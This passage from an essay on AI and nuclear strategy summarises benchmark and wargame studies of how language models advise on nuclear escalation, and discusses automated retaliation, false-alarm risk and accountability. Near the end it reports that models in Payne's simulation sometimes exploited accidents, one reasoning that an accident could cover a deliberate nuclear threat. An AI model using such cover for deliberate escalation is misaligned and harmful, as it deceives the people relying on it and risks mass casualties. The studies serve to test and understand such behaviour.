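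The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models a set of scenarios written by experts in international relations, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models chose nuclear threats 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of their answers when advising North Korea, and in 10 per cent when advising the United States.

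The results may differ from Payne's mostly because of the format. Jensen and colleagues asked separate questions, while Payne's models played long games against opponents that kept escalating, and every game ended with a winner. In some scenarios, Payne also told a player that its opportunity might not come again.

The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same question about a crisis all agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases its recommendations were split between nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation.

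None of this shows how human governments would behave. Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so they cannot say whether the models are more aggressive than human experts. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the human experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences, and they became more aggressive when the researchers asked them directly for a team's actions instead of having them simulate the team's discussion. Payne thinks AI simulations could become a powerful way to study crises, but only after researchers have checked them against known patterns of human reasoning.

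The simulations are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. Officers who relied on AI to plan strikes might also ask a language model whether to attack at all. They would then need to know how that model behaves under pressure, because results for one model are weak evidence of how another would behave.

### Automated retaliation

A government can try to make a threat more believable by giving up some control over it. If a machine will retaliate whatever the government's leaders decide, an opponent gains nothing by killing those leaders or betting that they will back down.

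The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that the system would watch for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and check whether it could still reach the country's leaders. If it could not, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official, so a person would still make the final decision.

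Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about a state that automates its nuclear weapons to get away with aggression. They surveyed British members of parliament and the British public about a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that helped Estonia. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated its nuclear weapons. Survey respondents do not face the pressures of a real crisis, but it is worrying that politicians reacted this way too.

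A state that kept its nuclear weapons could make its threats more believable by automating the weapons, which weakens Sauer's argument that nuclear threats are hard to believe. Automation would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely. The possibility of automation strengthens his case for eliminating nuclear weapons, since nobody could then automate them.

Governments would be even more tempted to use automation for mutually assured debilitation, because hidden drones that could retaliate by themselves would not need orders from leaders who might already be dead. Governments might also accept the risk of a mistake more readily than with nuclear weapons, because a mistaken strike on some airfields would not destroy a country. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear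 weapons, but that commitment would not apply to an arsenal without nuclear weapons.

Even a small error rate becomes serious over time. If each side's system had a 1 per cent chance every year of mistaking something harmless for an attack, the chance that at least one would make this mistake within ten years would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. The other side's system, working as intended, would then detect a real attack and retaliate. Requiring each system to wait for a second, independent warning would reduce the danger but would also give a real attack more time to destroy the drones.

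The Strategist also warns that automation could erode accountability. If a drone swarm killed 200 people at a headquarters because of a false alarm, it would be hard to say who was responsible. The officer who switched the system on would not have chosen the target, and the engineers who wrote the software would not have known when anyone would use it. Ministers could blame a malfunction. A leader who expects to escape blame for a mistake has less reason to prevent one, so weak accountability may make conflict more likely.

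It would also make real accidents harder to explain. In Payne's simulation, only the side that had an accident knew it was one. Models sometimes tried to exploit this, and one reasoned that its accident might cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Real governments could do the same, so a victim would have good reason to doubt a sincere apology.

One partial remedy is to let machines find targets and prepare strikes but require a named officer to approve each attack. Approval would take time, and the officer might be dead or unreachable. A state could reduce that risk by authorizing several officers in different places to retaliate, much as the Soviet system would have passed that authority to an official who was still alive. Each extra officer makes retaliation more certain but is also another person who could start a war by mistake.
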